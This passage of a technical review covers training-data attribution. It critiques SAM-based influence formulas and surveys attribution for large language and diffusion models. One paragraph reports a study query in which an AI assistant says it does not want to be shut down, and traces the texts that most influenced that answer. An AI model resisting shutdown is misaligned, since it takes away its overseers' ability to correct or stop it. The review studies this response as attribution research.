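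Ren and colleagues state the condition with the weight-decay term, then claim that it is equivalent to $\nabla J(\theta_\rho) = 0$, which is true only without weight decay. Even then, the condition rarely describes a real minimum. If the loss is convex, a zero gradient at $\theta_\rho$ means that the loss there is the lowest anywhere. But $\theta_\rho$ also has the highest loss within distance ρ of the final weights, so the loss would have to be constant throughout that region.

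To find the effect of an example, multiply its loss by $1+\varepsilon$ and differentiate the correct condition with respect to ε. Three things change: the example's own contribution to the gradient, the weights, and the perturbation. The perturbation changes partly because the weights move, which Ψ describes, and partly because the reweighted example tilts the slope even if the weights stay where they are. Write $\psi'$ for this direct effect, the derivative of ψ with respect to ε at fixed weights. The predicted effect of deletion is then

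$$\theta(D \setminus z_m) - \theta^* \approx \left[H_\rho(I + \Psi) + \gamma I\right]^{-1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z_m, \theta_\rho) + H_\rho\,\psi'\right]$$

One way SAM-HIF differs from this is that it multiplies the weight-decay term by $I + \Psi$, although weight decay acts on the weights, not the perturbed point. This mistake matters little when weight decay is weak.

The second and more serious difference is that SAM-HIF has no $\psi'$ term. Ren and colleagues keep it in their proof until the last step, where they drop it to save computation. As they note in their main text, this change in the perturbation goes to zero as the reweighting does, but it shrinks in proportion to ε, like the terms they keep, so it is a first-order term and belongs in the derivative.

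Its size follows from the one-step perturbation. With $g$ for the gradient of the training loss at the final weights and $\hat g$ for its direction,

$$\psi' = \frac{\rho}{\|g\|}\left(I - \hat g \hat g^\top\right)\frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z_m, \theta^*), \qquad \Psi = \frac{\rho}{\|g\|}\left(I - \hat g \hat g^\top\right)H$$

Both contain the factor $\rho/\|g\|$, which grows as the gradient at the final weights shrinks. In directions orthogonal to the gradient, the omitted term is five times as large as the term SAM-HIF keeps when ρ = 0.05, the gradient norm is 0.01 and the curvature is 1.

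The two effects on the perturbation also largely cancel. Suppose the Hessian and the example's gradient are about the same at $\theta^*$ and $\theta_\rho$. With Δ for the predicted change in the weights, $g_m$ for the example's gradient and $K = \frac{\rho}{\|g\|}(I - \hat g \hat g^\top)$, the full formula rearranges to

$$(I + HK)\left(H\Delta - \frac{1}{N}g_m\right) + \gamma\Delta = 0$$

When γ is small and the loss has no negative curvature, this gives almost exactly $\Delta = \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}g_m$, the ordinary influence function. Holding the perturbation fixed leaves out both effects, so it loses little accuracy. SAM-HIF includes only one of them, which makes its estimates too small.

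### A two-weight check

Suppose 100 data points in the plane have their mean at (2, 0), and one of them lies at (2, 10). The model is a single point whose two coordinates are its weights, and its loss on a data point is half the squared distance between the two points. The Hessian is the identity everywhere, and the one-step perturbation is the exact worst case.

With γ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.25, SAM's minimum is at (1.8, 0), because weight decay pulls the model towards the origin. The gradient there is (−0.2, 0), so the perturbation is (−0.25, 0). Deleting the point at (2, 10) slightly lowers the second coordinate of the mean, so the second weight also decreases.

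| Estimate | Change in the second weight |
|---|---|
| SAM-HIF as published | −0.036 |
| SAM-HIF with weight decay corrected | −0.040 |
| SAM-HIF with the direct effect restored | −0.080 |
| Perturbation held fixed | −0.080 |
| Full derivative | −0.090 |
| Actual change | −0.091 |

In this quadratic example, the published SAM-HIF formula is less accurate than the simpler one, mostly because it omits the direct effect. The example shows that SAM-HIF is not the derivative of SAM's solution, even when every assumption in the derivation holds, but it can't show how large the error is in a real network.

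The example works only with fairly strong weight decay. If ρ were 0.5 or more, SAM's minimum would be exactly at the mean, where perturbations of a given size raise the loss equally in every direction. The SAM objective has a kink there, so none of these derivatives exist. With more usual settings, such as ρ = 0.05 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the minimum would avoid the kink only if the data's mean were more than 100 units from the origin.

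Real SAM runs also end some distance from the idealized solution. Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, prove that SAM with a constant radius ρ and random batches may only reach the neighbourhood of a minimum, even for well-curved convex losses. For non-convex losses, even with full batches, they can guarantee only that the average squared gradient norm falls to about $\beta^2\rho^2$, where β bounds the curvature. If the gradient norm stays near βρ, the omitted direct effect is about as large as the term SAM-HIF keeps in the sharpest directions.

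The uphill step is also only a rough approximation of the worst case. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, plotted the loss around an image classifier during SAM training and found that the gradient after one uphill step often gave an inaccurate direction to the highest nearby loss, and that its accuracy varied a lot during training. SAM-GIF at least uses the perturbations that training applied, or close approximations to them, whereas the Hessian formulas require SAM to have converged.

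### The signs of the trajectory estimate

A training step moves the weights against the example's gradient, so deleting the example should add that gradient back. Ren and colleagues' first version of SAM-GIF, for full-batch training, has a minus sign in front of the sum. Subtracting it from the final weights therefore gives the right direction. Their version for random batches has no minus sign, but they still subtract it:

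$$\text{published: } \theta^* - \text{SAM-GIF}(z_m), \qquad \text{correct: } \theta^* + \text{SAM-GIF}(z_m)$$

The published formula adds the example's push a second time instead of subtracting it. In the three-number example with ρ = 0, the weight is 2.625 after three steps on 1, 2 and 6, and the 6 has pushed it up by a total of 2.375. Without the 6, the weight would have been 1.06. The published formula predicts 5.0, and the corrected formula predicts 0.25.

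The influence scores contain a second error. Ren and colleagues define the score as the validation loss before removal minus the loss after it, and call examples with positive scores valuable. Under this definition, a positive score means that removing the example lowers the loss, so the example is harmful. For SAM-GIF, the two errors cancel, and positive scores do mark valuable examples. SAM-HIF has the correct sign, so its positive scores mark harmful examples, contrary to the paper's interpretation. The pseudocode for SAM-HIF also adds a Hessian-vector product where the Neumann series subtracts it, which would make the iteration diverge in strongly curved directions.

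These are probably errors in the paper and not in the experiments. Using SAM-GIF to edit a model as if harmful examples had been removed from its training data raised accuracy, and doing the same for valuable examples lowered it. The opposite sign would most likely have reversed both results.

### Accuracy after removing data

In their main experiment, Ren and colleagues removed random training examples and compared retraining with SAM on the remaining data to shifting the existing weights by the predicted change. The table gives test accuracy for the updated models. These were wide residual networks for the first three datasets and ResNet-50 for the last two, which contain bird and food photographs.

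| Dataset | Retrained | Perturbation held fixed | SAM-HIF | SAM-GIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9500 ± 0.0061 | 0.9323 ± 0.0110 | 0.9443 ± 0.0121 | 0.9497 ± 0.0142 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7890 ± 0.0311 | 0.7208 ± 0.0142 | 0.7213 ± 0.0239 | 0.7227 ± 0.0469 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.6835 ± 0.0460 | 0.6478 ± 0.0125 | 0.6516 ± 0.0213 | 0.6446 ± 0.0122 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.6336 ± 0.005 | 0.6178 ± 0.003 | 0.6213 ± 0.005 | 0.6244 ± 0.004 |
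| Food-101 | 0.7436 ± 0.031 | 0.6918 ± 0.014 | 0.7022 ± 0.024 | 0.7189 ± 0.047 |

These methods are much faster than retraining. On CIFAR-10, retraining took 3,517 seconds, compared with 41 for SAM-HIF, 11 for the simple formula and 5 for SAM-GIF. The accuracy results are harder to interpret because the error bars of SAM-GIF and SAM-HIF overlap on all five datasets. SAM-GIF came closest to retraining on four of them, and SAM-HIF came closest on Mini-ImageNet.

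Accuracy after removing random examples is a weak test of attribution. A random sample includes both helpful and harmful examples, whose effects partly cancel, and a network retrained without a few percent of its data is usually about as accurate as before. The unedited model might therefore have matched the retrained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as closely as SAM-GIF did. Ren and colleagues don't report the unedited model's accuracy, which is the most important baseline for this test.

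On CIFAR-100, the edits may have lowered accuracy. The unedited model trained on more data than the retrained one, so its accuracy should have been around 0.79 or higher, yet all three edited models scored near 0.72. If editing tends to lower accuracy, a method that underestimates every change will look better than one that estimates its size correctly. This could explain why SAM-HIF beat the simple formula on every dataset, despite the missing term.

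Removing examples that the scores rate as valuable is a better test, because the result depends on the ranking. Retraining without the 10% of CIFAR-10 examples rated most valuable gave an accuracy of 0.8432. The edited models reached 0.8412 with SAM-HIF, 0.8311 with SAM-GIF and 0.8212 with the simple formula. A fall of this size under retraining is reasonable evidence that the top of the ranking contains useful examples. It gives little information about the order of the rest, or about the effect of any one example on any one prediction.

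### Noisy labels and other baselines

Ren and colleagues also changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained with SAM. Removing the quarter of the images with the lowest SAM-GIF scores raised accuracy by about 0.06. The lowest-scoring 40% contained over 90% of the wrong labels, whereas a random 40% would contain about 40% of them. On CIFAR-100, Mini-ImageNet and handwritten digits, the lowest-scoring 40% contained about 80% of the wrong labels.

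SAM may make wrong labels easier to find. Foret and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, and its accuracy on clean test images was 93.4% with SAM and 68.8% without. A network that fits wrong labels less closely has a higher loss on them, so they should be easier to find with any gradient-based score.

The comparison with existing methods used a network that was trained for only 60 epochs and reached an accuracy of 0.8132. The researchers used each method to identify the worst 10% of the training data, then retrained the network without that data.

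| Method | Accuracy after removing its worst 10% |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.8321 ± 0.0061 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.8323 ± 0.0110 |
| SAM-GIF | 0.8423 ± 0.0142 |
| SAM-GIF, weights edited without retraining | 0.8401 ± 0.0142 |

SAM-GIF's lead of 0.01 is smaller than its error bar. The comparison also omits plain TracIn and HYDRA, which follow the trajectory without SAM's perturbation, so it can't show whether any advantage comes from the perturbation or from using several checkpoints. In a separate test, SAM-GIF's accuracy moved closer to that of retraining as the number of checkpoints rose to ten, but accuracy is too weak a measure of influence to settle the question.

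Machine unlearning is the study of how to edit a model to remove data. Tang and Khanna, in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, report that SAM improves various unlearning methods when used in either the original training or the unlearning. Successful unlearning is different, however, from predicting what retraining would have produced for a particular query.

### The experiment that would decide

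Ren and colleagues do not report a linear datamodeling score, the test most likely to show whether SAM needs its own formulas. At 3,517 seconds per run, SAM training on the usual 100 random halves of CIFAR-10, with five seeds for each, would take about 20 days on one graphics card. It would take less in practice because the training sets are half the full size, and a smaller network would reduce the time further.

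The comparison should include ordinary influence functions at the final weights, the same formula at the worst-case point, SAM-HIF with and without the missing term, SAM-GIF, and TracIn or HYDRA. All the Hessian-based methods should use the same damping and an equally accurate solver. Repeating the test at several values of ρ, including zero, would provide a check, because the Hessian formulas are identical at ρ = 0 and their estimates should diverge as ρ grows if the perturbation matters. If the estimates don't diverge, the ordinary influence function is good enough for SAM-trained models.

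A second test could check the derivation alone on a very small network. With a few thousand parameters and full-batch SAM, researchers could compute every matrix exactly, slightly reduce one example's weight in the loss, and retrain from the same starting point. If training settles at a smooth solution, the full derivative should match the measured change. If training keeps jumping around a kink, no final-weight formula of this kind will work, and differentiating through the actual training steps, as MAGIC does, would be more promising.

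The retraining scores from Kim and colleagues could also serve as a reference. They already describe how single CIFAR-100 images affect single test images under SAM, so a method could be tested on whether it predicts the strongest of those effects.

### Flat validation minima

Flatness can also help by changing the weights at which influence is computed. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, start with an ordinary network trained on noisy labels. They argue that the main error in its influence scores comes from estimating the change in validation loss, not from the inverse Hessian. If the validation loss is sharply curved around the final weights, a linear estimate of its change will be wrong even when the predicted change in the weights is perfect.

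Their method takes the trained network and tunes it on a separate validation set with clean labels, using SAM to find a flat minimum. In the image experiments this took 1,000 steps. With $\tilde\theta$ for the tuned weights and $\tilde H_{\text{val}}$ for the Hessian of the validation loss there, a training example's score is

$$\text{score}(z_m) = \nabla L(z_m, \tilde\theta)^\top\,\tilde H_{\text{val}}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m, \tilde\theta)$$

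The formula comes from adding a small amount of the training example's loss to the validation objective. At a minimum of the validation loss the slope is zero, so the first-order change vanishes and only the curvature term remains. Any movement away from the minimum raises the loss, so every score is positive. A large score means that fitting the example conflicts strongly with fitting the validation data. In their tests for bad labels, Ye and colleagues treat the highest-scoring examples as mislabelled. The derivation takes SAM's radius to zero, so SAM affects only the weights at which they evaluate the formula.

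They motivate the method with an upper bound on the probability that an influence score has the wrong sign:

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \leq \exp\left(-\frac{2\mu^2}{R_\rho^2}\right)$$

$R_\rho$ is the highest validation loss within distance ρ of the weights, and μ measures how far the average scores of helpful and harmful examples are from zero. A flatter minimum with a low loss makes the bound smaller. The bound may have suggested a useful method, but it doesn't apply to that method, because the theorem requires harmful examples to have negative scores on average and the new scores are never negative.

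The main experiments used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with real labelling mistakes by human annotators. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a method ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled image as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one. Random guessing would give 50. The CIFAR-10 figures are for the noisiest set of labels.

| Method | Tuned on clean validation data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
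|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | No | 65.7 | 56.1 |
| Influence functions (LiSSA) | No | 65.8 | 57.5 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | No | 72.2 | 60.3 |
| EK-FAC at the best checkpoint | No | 80.2 | 62.7 |
| GEX, which combines 32 tuned networks | Yes | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Ye and colleagues, ordinary tuning | Yes | 95.9 | 89.8 |
| Ye and colleagues, SAM tuning | Yes | 96.5 | 90.8 |

Most of the improvement comes with tuning on clean data and the new score, and flatness adds at most one point. Another test on the SAM-tuned CIFAR-10 network separates the effect of the score from that of the tuning. The standard influence function scored 41.5, worse than guessing. Replacing its estimate of the loss change with the curvature term raised the score to 95.9, and also using the validation Hessian for the weight change raised it to 96.5. A simple diagonal approximation of that Hessian did slightly better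 than LiSSA or DataInf, so the details of the curvature seem to matter little for this task.

Flatness made a bigger difference when the researchers used the scores to choose a new label for each CIFAR-100 training image. The chosen label was correct 70.6% of the time after SAM tuning and 58.1% after ordinary tuning. This gap may mostly reflect a better classifier, though. The gradient is usually smallest for the label the network already considers most probable, so choosing the label with the smallest gradient is close to using the network's own prediction.

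The tests on language and image generators measured how well each score found training examples of the same type as a query. The new score generally did better than TracIn and DataInf, but tuning for flatness made almost no difference. Neither these tests nor those on bad labels involved retraining to check influence.

The method can help someone with a trusted validation set clean a noisy dataset, whether or not the original network was trained with SAM. It can't explain an output of a SAM-trained model, because it changes the weights before scoring the examples and the scores don't show whether an example raised or lowered the query's loss. SAM-GIF and the Hessian formulas are at least aimed at explaining such outputs.

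## Large generative models, where retraining is rarely affordable

For a large language model, the usual LDS test would take hundreds of pretraining runs. Researchers testing attribution on such models therefore have to use tests that don't require retraining, and these measure somewhat different things.

### Substitutes for retraining

One substitute for retraining a large model is to train a smaller language model, with around 100 million weights, several times on chosen text and hope that the results carry over to larger ones. Researchers can also keep a large pretrained model and repeat only a short final stage, such as fine-tuning. This produces true retraining results for a large model, but only for the data in that stage.

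A third option is to plant data. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, fine-tuned an image generator on a chosen picture and used the images it produced as queries. The chosen picture certainly influenced those images, so a good method should rank it near the top. But fine-tuning on one picture gives it far more influence than a picture normally has in pretraining, so a method that finds it may still miss weaker influences.

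Unlearning replaces retraining with a short edit to the finished model. *GUDA* applies it to groups of training images, such as those in one artistic style, and uses a little extra training to approximate a model trained without the group. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024) instead unlearns the generated image, then looks for the training images whose loss has changed most.

This reversal works because the influence formula is symmetric. Suppose unlearning moves the weights by a small multiple $c$ of $H^{-1}\nabla f$, which raises the loss on the generated image while disturbing the rest of the training data as little as possible. The loss on a training image then changes by

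$$c\,\nabla L(z_m)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla f$$

which is the influence function apart from a constant factor. One unlearning run and a loss calculation for each training image can therefore replace a gradient for each training image. The match breaks down if unlearning moves the weights in another direction or too far, so the method still needs checking, and *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* did retrain from scratch to check it. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, who also use unlearning, consider existing attribution methods too unreliable for practical use.

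### Influence functions on 52 billion weights

Until 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image classifiers with 300 million weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights, using EK-FAC to approximate the inverse Hessian. Most of the remaining computation was for training gradients. They reduced it by using each gradient for dozens of queries at once and, in some searches, by first selecting candidate texts with TF-IDF, a keyword-matching score.

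Grosse et al. (2023) checked EK-FAC's scores against the proximal Bregman response function, which describes unlearning one example while changing as little else as possible. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. They did not retrain any model to test whether this function matches what happens in training, and they expected influence functions to miss large reorganizations of a network. Their findings about the largest models therefore describe the influence scores, not the measured effects of changing the training data.

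In their best-known example, the query is an AI assistant saying it does not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 highest-scoring texts shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the second was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. For queries that involved programming, mathematics or more than one language, the highest-scoring texts were also more abstractly related to the query in larger models.

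Influence scores were spread over many texts, which suggests that the models were rarely repeating a handful of memorized passages. A text's influence fell almost to zero if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the prompt.

The shift with size may well reflect how larger models generalize, but EK-FAC's errors could also change with size, and it is hard to distinguish these explanations without retraining. The analysis covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, not attention, and only a fraction of the pretraining text. It also used pretrained models, although the assistant's answer about being shut down came from a fine-tuned model.

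### Removing known text

Later work asked whether high-scoring texts are the ones a model learned from. Much of it used TrackStar, a method for pretraining data that Chang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It shortens the gradients, adjusts them for curvature, and compares only their directions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\tilde g_q^\top R^{-1}\,\tilde g_m}{\|R^{-1/2}\tilde g_q\|\;\|R^{-1/2}\tilde g_m\|}$$

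The matrix $R$ replaces the Hessian. For each layer, it averages the outer products of compressed gradients with themselves over training examples and queries. Dividing by the gradient norms keeps a few texts with huge gradients from ranking at the top for every query, but the score no longer estimates how much deleting a training example would change the output.

Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse than BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, at finding texts that state a given fact. This doesn't prove TrackStar is worse at finding influence, because a model may have learned the fact from texts that never state it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tried to settle this question by controlling the model's training data.

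They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every training sentence that had it. They trained one GPT-2-type model on the full text and another on the filtered text, and kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences should account for the first model's success on these items, so a good method should rank those sentences highly. Each item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one. The researchers scored a training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, which should cancel whatever the two have in common.

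The grammar experiments used up to 5.6 billion tokens of text and tested four patterns: quantifiers after "there are", reflexive pronouns, word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative context. They compared K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity, all with compressed gradients of unit length. Of the three, K-FAC did best on all four patterns and gradient similarity was the weakest overall. In the best case, the target pattern appeared in 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for "there are", up to 51% for questions and negative contexts, and 30% for reflexives. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, since it only has to look for words like "himself".

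Most of the other high-scoring sentences were more weakly related to the pattern. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself" because it links the same noun to a masculine pronoun.

Facts were harder to trace. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind, but at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, K-FAC's top ten contained both halves 19% of the time and only one half 66% of the time. About a fifth were fragments without a full verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to the unit-length gradients, since a single name makes up most of a very short text.

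The test itself may account for part of the low score for facts. The Wikipedia model had learned 20.5% of 3,221 facts, and filtering lowered this by only 3.2 points, or about 100 facts. But 261 facts went from right to wrong, so roughly 160 went from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the multiple-choice format, in which removing sentences about Warsaw can stop the model from choosing it over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. However, the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, and only one of each was trained. If chance caused some of the 261 losses, the removed sentences were not responsible for those facts, and no method should have linked the two.

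### Whether the indirect evidence matters

The weaker matches in grammar would count as errors if they had no effect on the model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested for an effect by retraining. They trained five language models with about 67 million weights on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and calculated EK-FAC scores for 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest. Then they retrained with the same starting weights and data order.

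Accuracy on new test sentences fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra loss was 12 percentage points, and there was an extra loss for every phenomenon in all five models. Removing sentences that BM25 picked lowered accuracy less. The effect was also specific to each phenomenon, since removing the evidence for one lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

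This is good evidence that EK-FAC finds influential groups of sentences even when the sentences look like misses, which makes low precision in tests like that of Sindlinger and colleagues less worrying, at least for grammar. However, Dai and colleagues averaged each query gradient over hundreds of test sentences, which removes much of the noise in a single-query score. The extra loss of 12 points from 60,000 sentences also averages only 0.0002 points per sentence, far too little to measure one sentence at a time.

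### Exact attribution while a model learns arithmetic

Neither of these experiments used a trajectory method, but Lee and colleagues did. They applied MAGIC, which differentiates exactly through training, to small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single sums, verbal instructions and short programs. The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, and the test consisted of 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying. A model with 152 million weights eventually solved all 200.

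MAGIC failed on a complete run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-weight model. The gradient it carries backwards through training grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and at 0.5% it reaches the largest number standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold after about 18,000 steps. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined, presumably those for the text used earliest. Clipping the gradient whenever it grew too large gave finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With 12 retrained models each, neither result is distinguishable from chance.

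Results were much better for short stretches of training. Starting from a saved checkpoint, Lee and colleagues trained for 100 steps on new text, calculated scores for that text alone, and repeated the steps after removing a random 1% of it. For the larger model, the median LDS was 0.99 before the skill appeared, 0.86 as it was appearing, and 0.99 at two later points. A gradient dot product at the starting checkpoint never scored above 0.21 in the settings where they tried it.

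With 256 blocks of text per step, the smaller model's LDS fell as the stretch got longer, from between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Larger batches gave higher scores but also meant fewer steps, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from batch size and how much from the number of steps.

The small constant $\epsilon$ that MAGIC needs inside Adam's square root had to fall within a narrow range. With $m$ and $v$ for Adam's two running averages,

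$$\text{step} \propto \frac{m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}$$

With no constant, even the scores for short stretches were not finite. A constant of 0.000001 gave an LDS of 0.96. At 0.0001, the model no longer learned arithmetic and solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 189 after ordinary training. This can happen because a larger constant shrinks the training steps. For a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001, steps fall to 71% of their usual size with the smaller constant and 10% with the larger one.

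No constant tested both preserved learning and gave stable scores for the whole run. MAGIC's near-perfect results on CIFAR-10 and on fine-tuned language models therefore may not hold for pretraining from scratch. A developer can validate scores for short stretches of training, but those scores leave out everything the model learned before the stretch.

Rankings of individual blocks did not carry over from one run to another, as noted earlier, but patterns among the four formats did. Worked examples and single sums made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. Their average score was close to zero, which might suggest that they hardly mattered. Yet when the researchers removed all the worked examples and trained for eight more passes, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with 148 after removing the same amount of random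 text. (Worked examples also had the same layout as the test, so the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic.)

### Accuracy and cost on the same hardware

Few experiments have run both families of methods on the same large model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did so on three language models in *dattri-LLM*, as a test of their software library of the same name. They trained each model for 16 further steps on 512 short passages of Wikipedia text, then replayed those steps 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in loss, and the time taken to score 64 queries on one GPU. AdamW-influence is the trajectory method that accounts for the optimizer's running averages.

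| Method | GPT-2, 0.12 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.845 (1,137 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | Out of disk space |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 weights per layer | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
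| EK-FAC, compressed gradients | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

AdamW-influence gave the best combination of accuracy and speed on the two larger models, even though it used only small random samples of the weights and averaged the results over ten of them. MAGIC's derivative is exact, so its score of 0.833 on GPT-2 is probably close to the best any linear estimate could achieve in this test. EK-FAC needs no record of training and still reached about 0.7 on the smallest model, but it fell further behind on the larger ones.

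The test favours trajectory methods because it compares predictions with the effect of deleting data from one fixed run, keeping the same starting weights and batches. It also uses very few steps and a peak learning rate of 0.00001, the conditions under which Deng and colleagues had found AdamW-influence most accurate. The results don't measure how well the methods predict retraining averaged over seeds. With only 50 deletions per model, differences of a few hundredths mean little.

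The times are hard to compare, partly because Liu and colleagues ran MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar in an older library, Bergson. When they ran EK-FAC in both libraries, the correlations were almost the same, but Bergson took about ten times as long. The software may therefore account for some of SOURCE's nearly eight hours on Qwen2.5. The times also exclude the training run, during which a trajectory method has to save its records.

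Computing time limits even the faster methods at full scale. In a separate speed test with compressed gradients, *dattri-LLM* ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights, processing 5.6 passages of 512 tokens per second on four high-end processors. At that rate, scoring a trillion tokens would take about 11 years, so searches of a pretraining corpus usually cover only a small sample.

### Influence in image generators

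A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise added to images. It generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The natural quantity to measure is the probability that the model would generate a given image, but this is hard to calculate, so Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, mainly used the model's training loss on the image.

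They also adapted K-FAC and EK-FAC to these models, using the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the empirical Fisher matrix used in earlier versions of TRAK for diffusion models. The generators were small enough to retrain on random halves of the data, and this retraining gave the following LDS results for the loss on generated images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, two classes | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench (paintings) |
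|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of image content (CLIP) | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.052 |
| TRAK | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.098 |
| TRAK with an altered loss | 0.209 | 0.154 | 0.138 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.267 | 0.226 | 0.169 |
| One retrained model per subset | 0.503 | 0.412 | 0.213 |

The last row uses a single retrained model to predict the average of several others trained on the same subset. Its scores are low because of seed noise, and a perfect prediction of the average would score higher. EK-FAC scores well below good estimates on classifiers, but on ArtBench its score is close to that of actual retraining. Content similarity hardly predicts influence, although a person looking for the source of an image would probably start there.

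These figures use the best damping for each method, and finding it requires a set of retrained models. With a default damping, EK-FAC's score on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, to 0.204, while the scores for both versions of TRAK fell much more. EK-FAC is therefore the safer choice for a generator too large to retrain.

Removing the 10% of two-class images that EK-FAC rated most influential changed the loss about twice as much as removing a random 10%. The predicted sizes and signs of the changes were less reliable. Influence functions often predicted that removing a group of images would lower the loss on a generated image, but removal nearly always raised it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found that, with enough training data, a generated image was about equally probable whichever half of the data they removed.

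### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how this independence grows with the size of the training set. They generated an image, removed one unit of training data, and generated the image again from the same random noise. A unit could be a single picture, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist. With $y$ for the original image and $y_{\setminus i}$ for the version without unit $i$, they define the counterfactual radius as the largest change that any single removal produces:

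$$r(y) = \max_i\; d\big(y,\, y_{\setminus i}\big)$$

Because retraining for every unit was impractical, each generator averages the predictions of several component models. Each unit is used to train half of the components, and no two units share the same half. Switching off every component trained on a unit removes that unit. Every other unit was used to train at least one of the remaining components, so no other unit is removed. There are 184,756 ways to choose half of twenty components, enough to give every picture in the largest dataset used a different half.

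Across 24 such generators, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the average radius fell as the training set grew. This held for pictures, people and artists, and for differences in both content and pixels. Because removing one picture from a larger collection is a smaller change, Dai and Gifford also divided handwritten digits into 96 units, so that each removal took out the same share of the data. The radius still fell as the training set grew.

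Attribution by similarity became less reliable as the training collections grew. In one example, a generator was trained on 1,336 artworks, and the training picture closest to its output was *Man in Prayer*, which may be by Robert Campin. Removing Campin's works from the training set changed the output noticeably. With 50,000 artworks, the picture closest to another output was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works barely changed that output.

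Switching off half of the components should, if anything, exaggerate the effect of a removal, which makes the small changes more convincing. But an average over many components may depend less on any one image than an ordinary generator does. Dai and Gifford checked their result by training 1,282 ordinary models from scratch, but only on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. Applying the conclusion to commercial generators, which may train on a billion images, is an extrapolation. They also acknowledge that large generators produce near-copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million, and such an output could still depend on a single source.

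The likely explanation is redundancy. A model that learns to render clouds from thousands of paintings does not need any particular one. The same may apply to language models, though Dai and Gifford did not test any.

The top of an attribution ranking can therefore be correct and still contain no example that made a visible difference, because every method returns a highest-scoring example for every query, including queries for which no single deletion matters. Ranks and unit-length gradients hide this because they discard the size of the effect. An example's score is more informative when reported as a predicted change in the output, alongside the change that a new random seed would cause. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the earlier estimate put the change from a new seed at about 200 times the change from the example.

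The experiments on grammar and arithmetic show that this affects group scores less, but adding up individual scores can understate a redundant group's contribution, as it does for near-duplicates. If any one of 1,000 artists is enough for the model to learn a feature, each artist's leave-one-out influence is zero, while the Shapley value would give each a thousandth of the credit. Dai and Gifford raise the related copyright concern that a company could argue no particular artist influenced an output, simply because it trained on so many.
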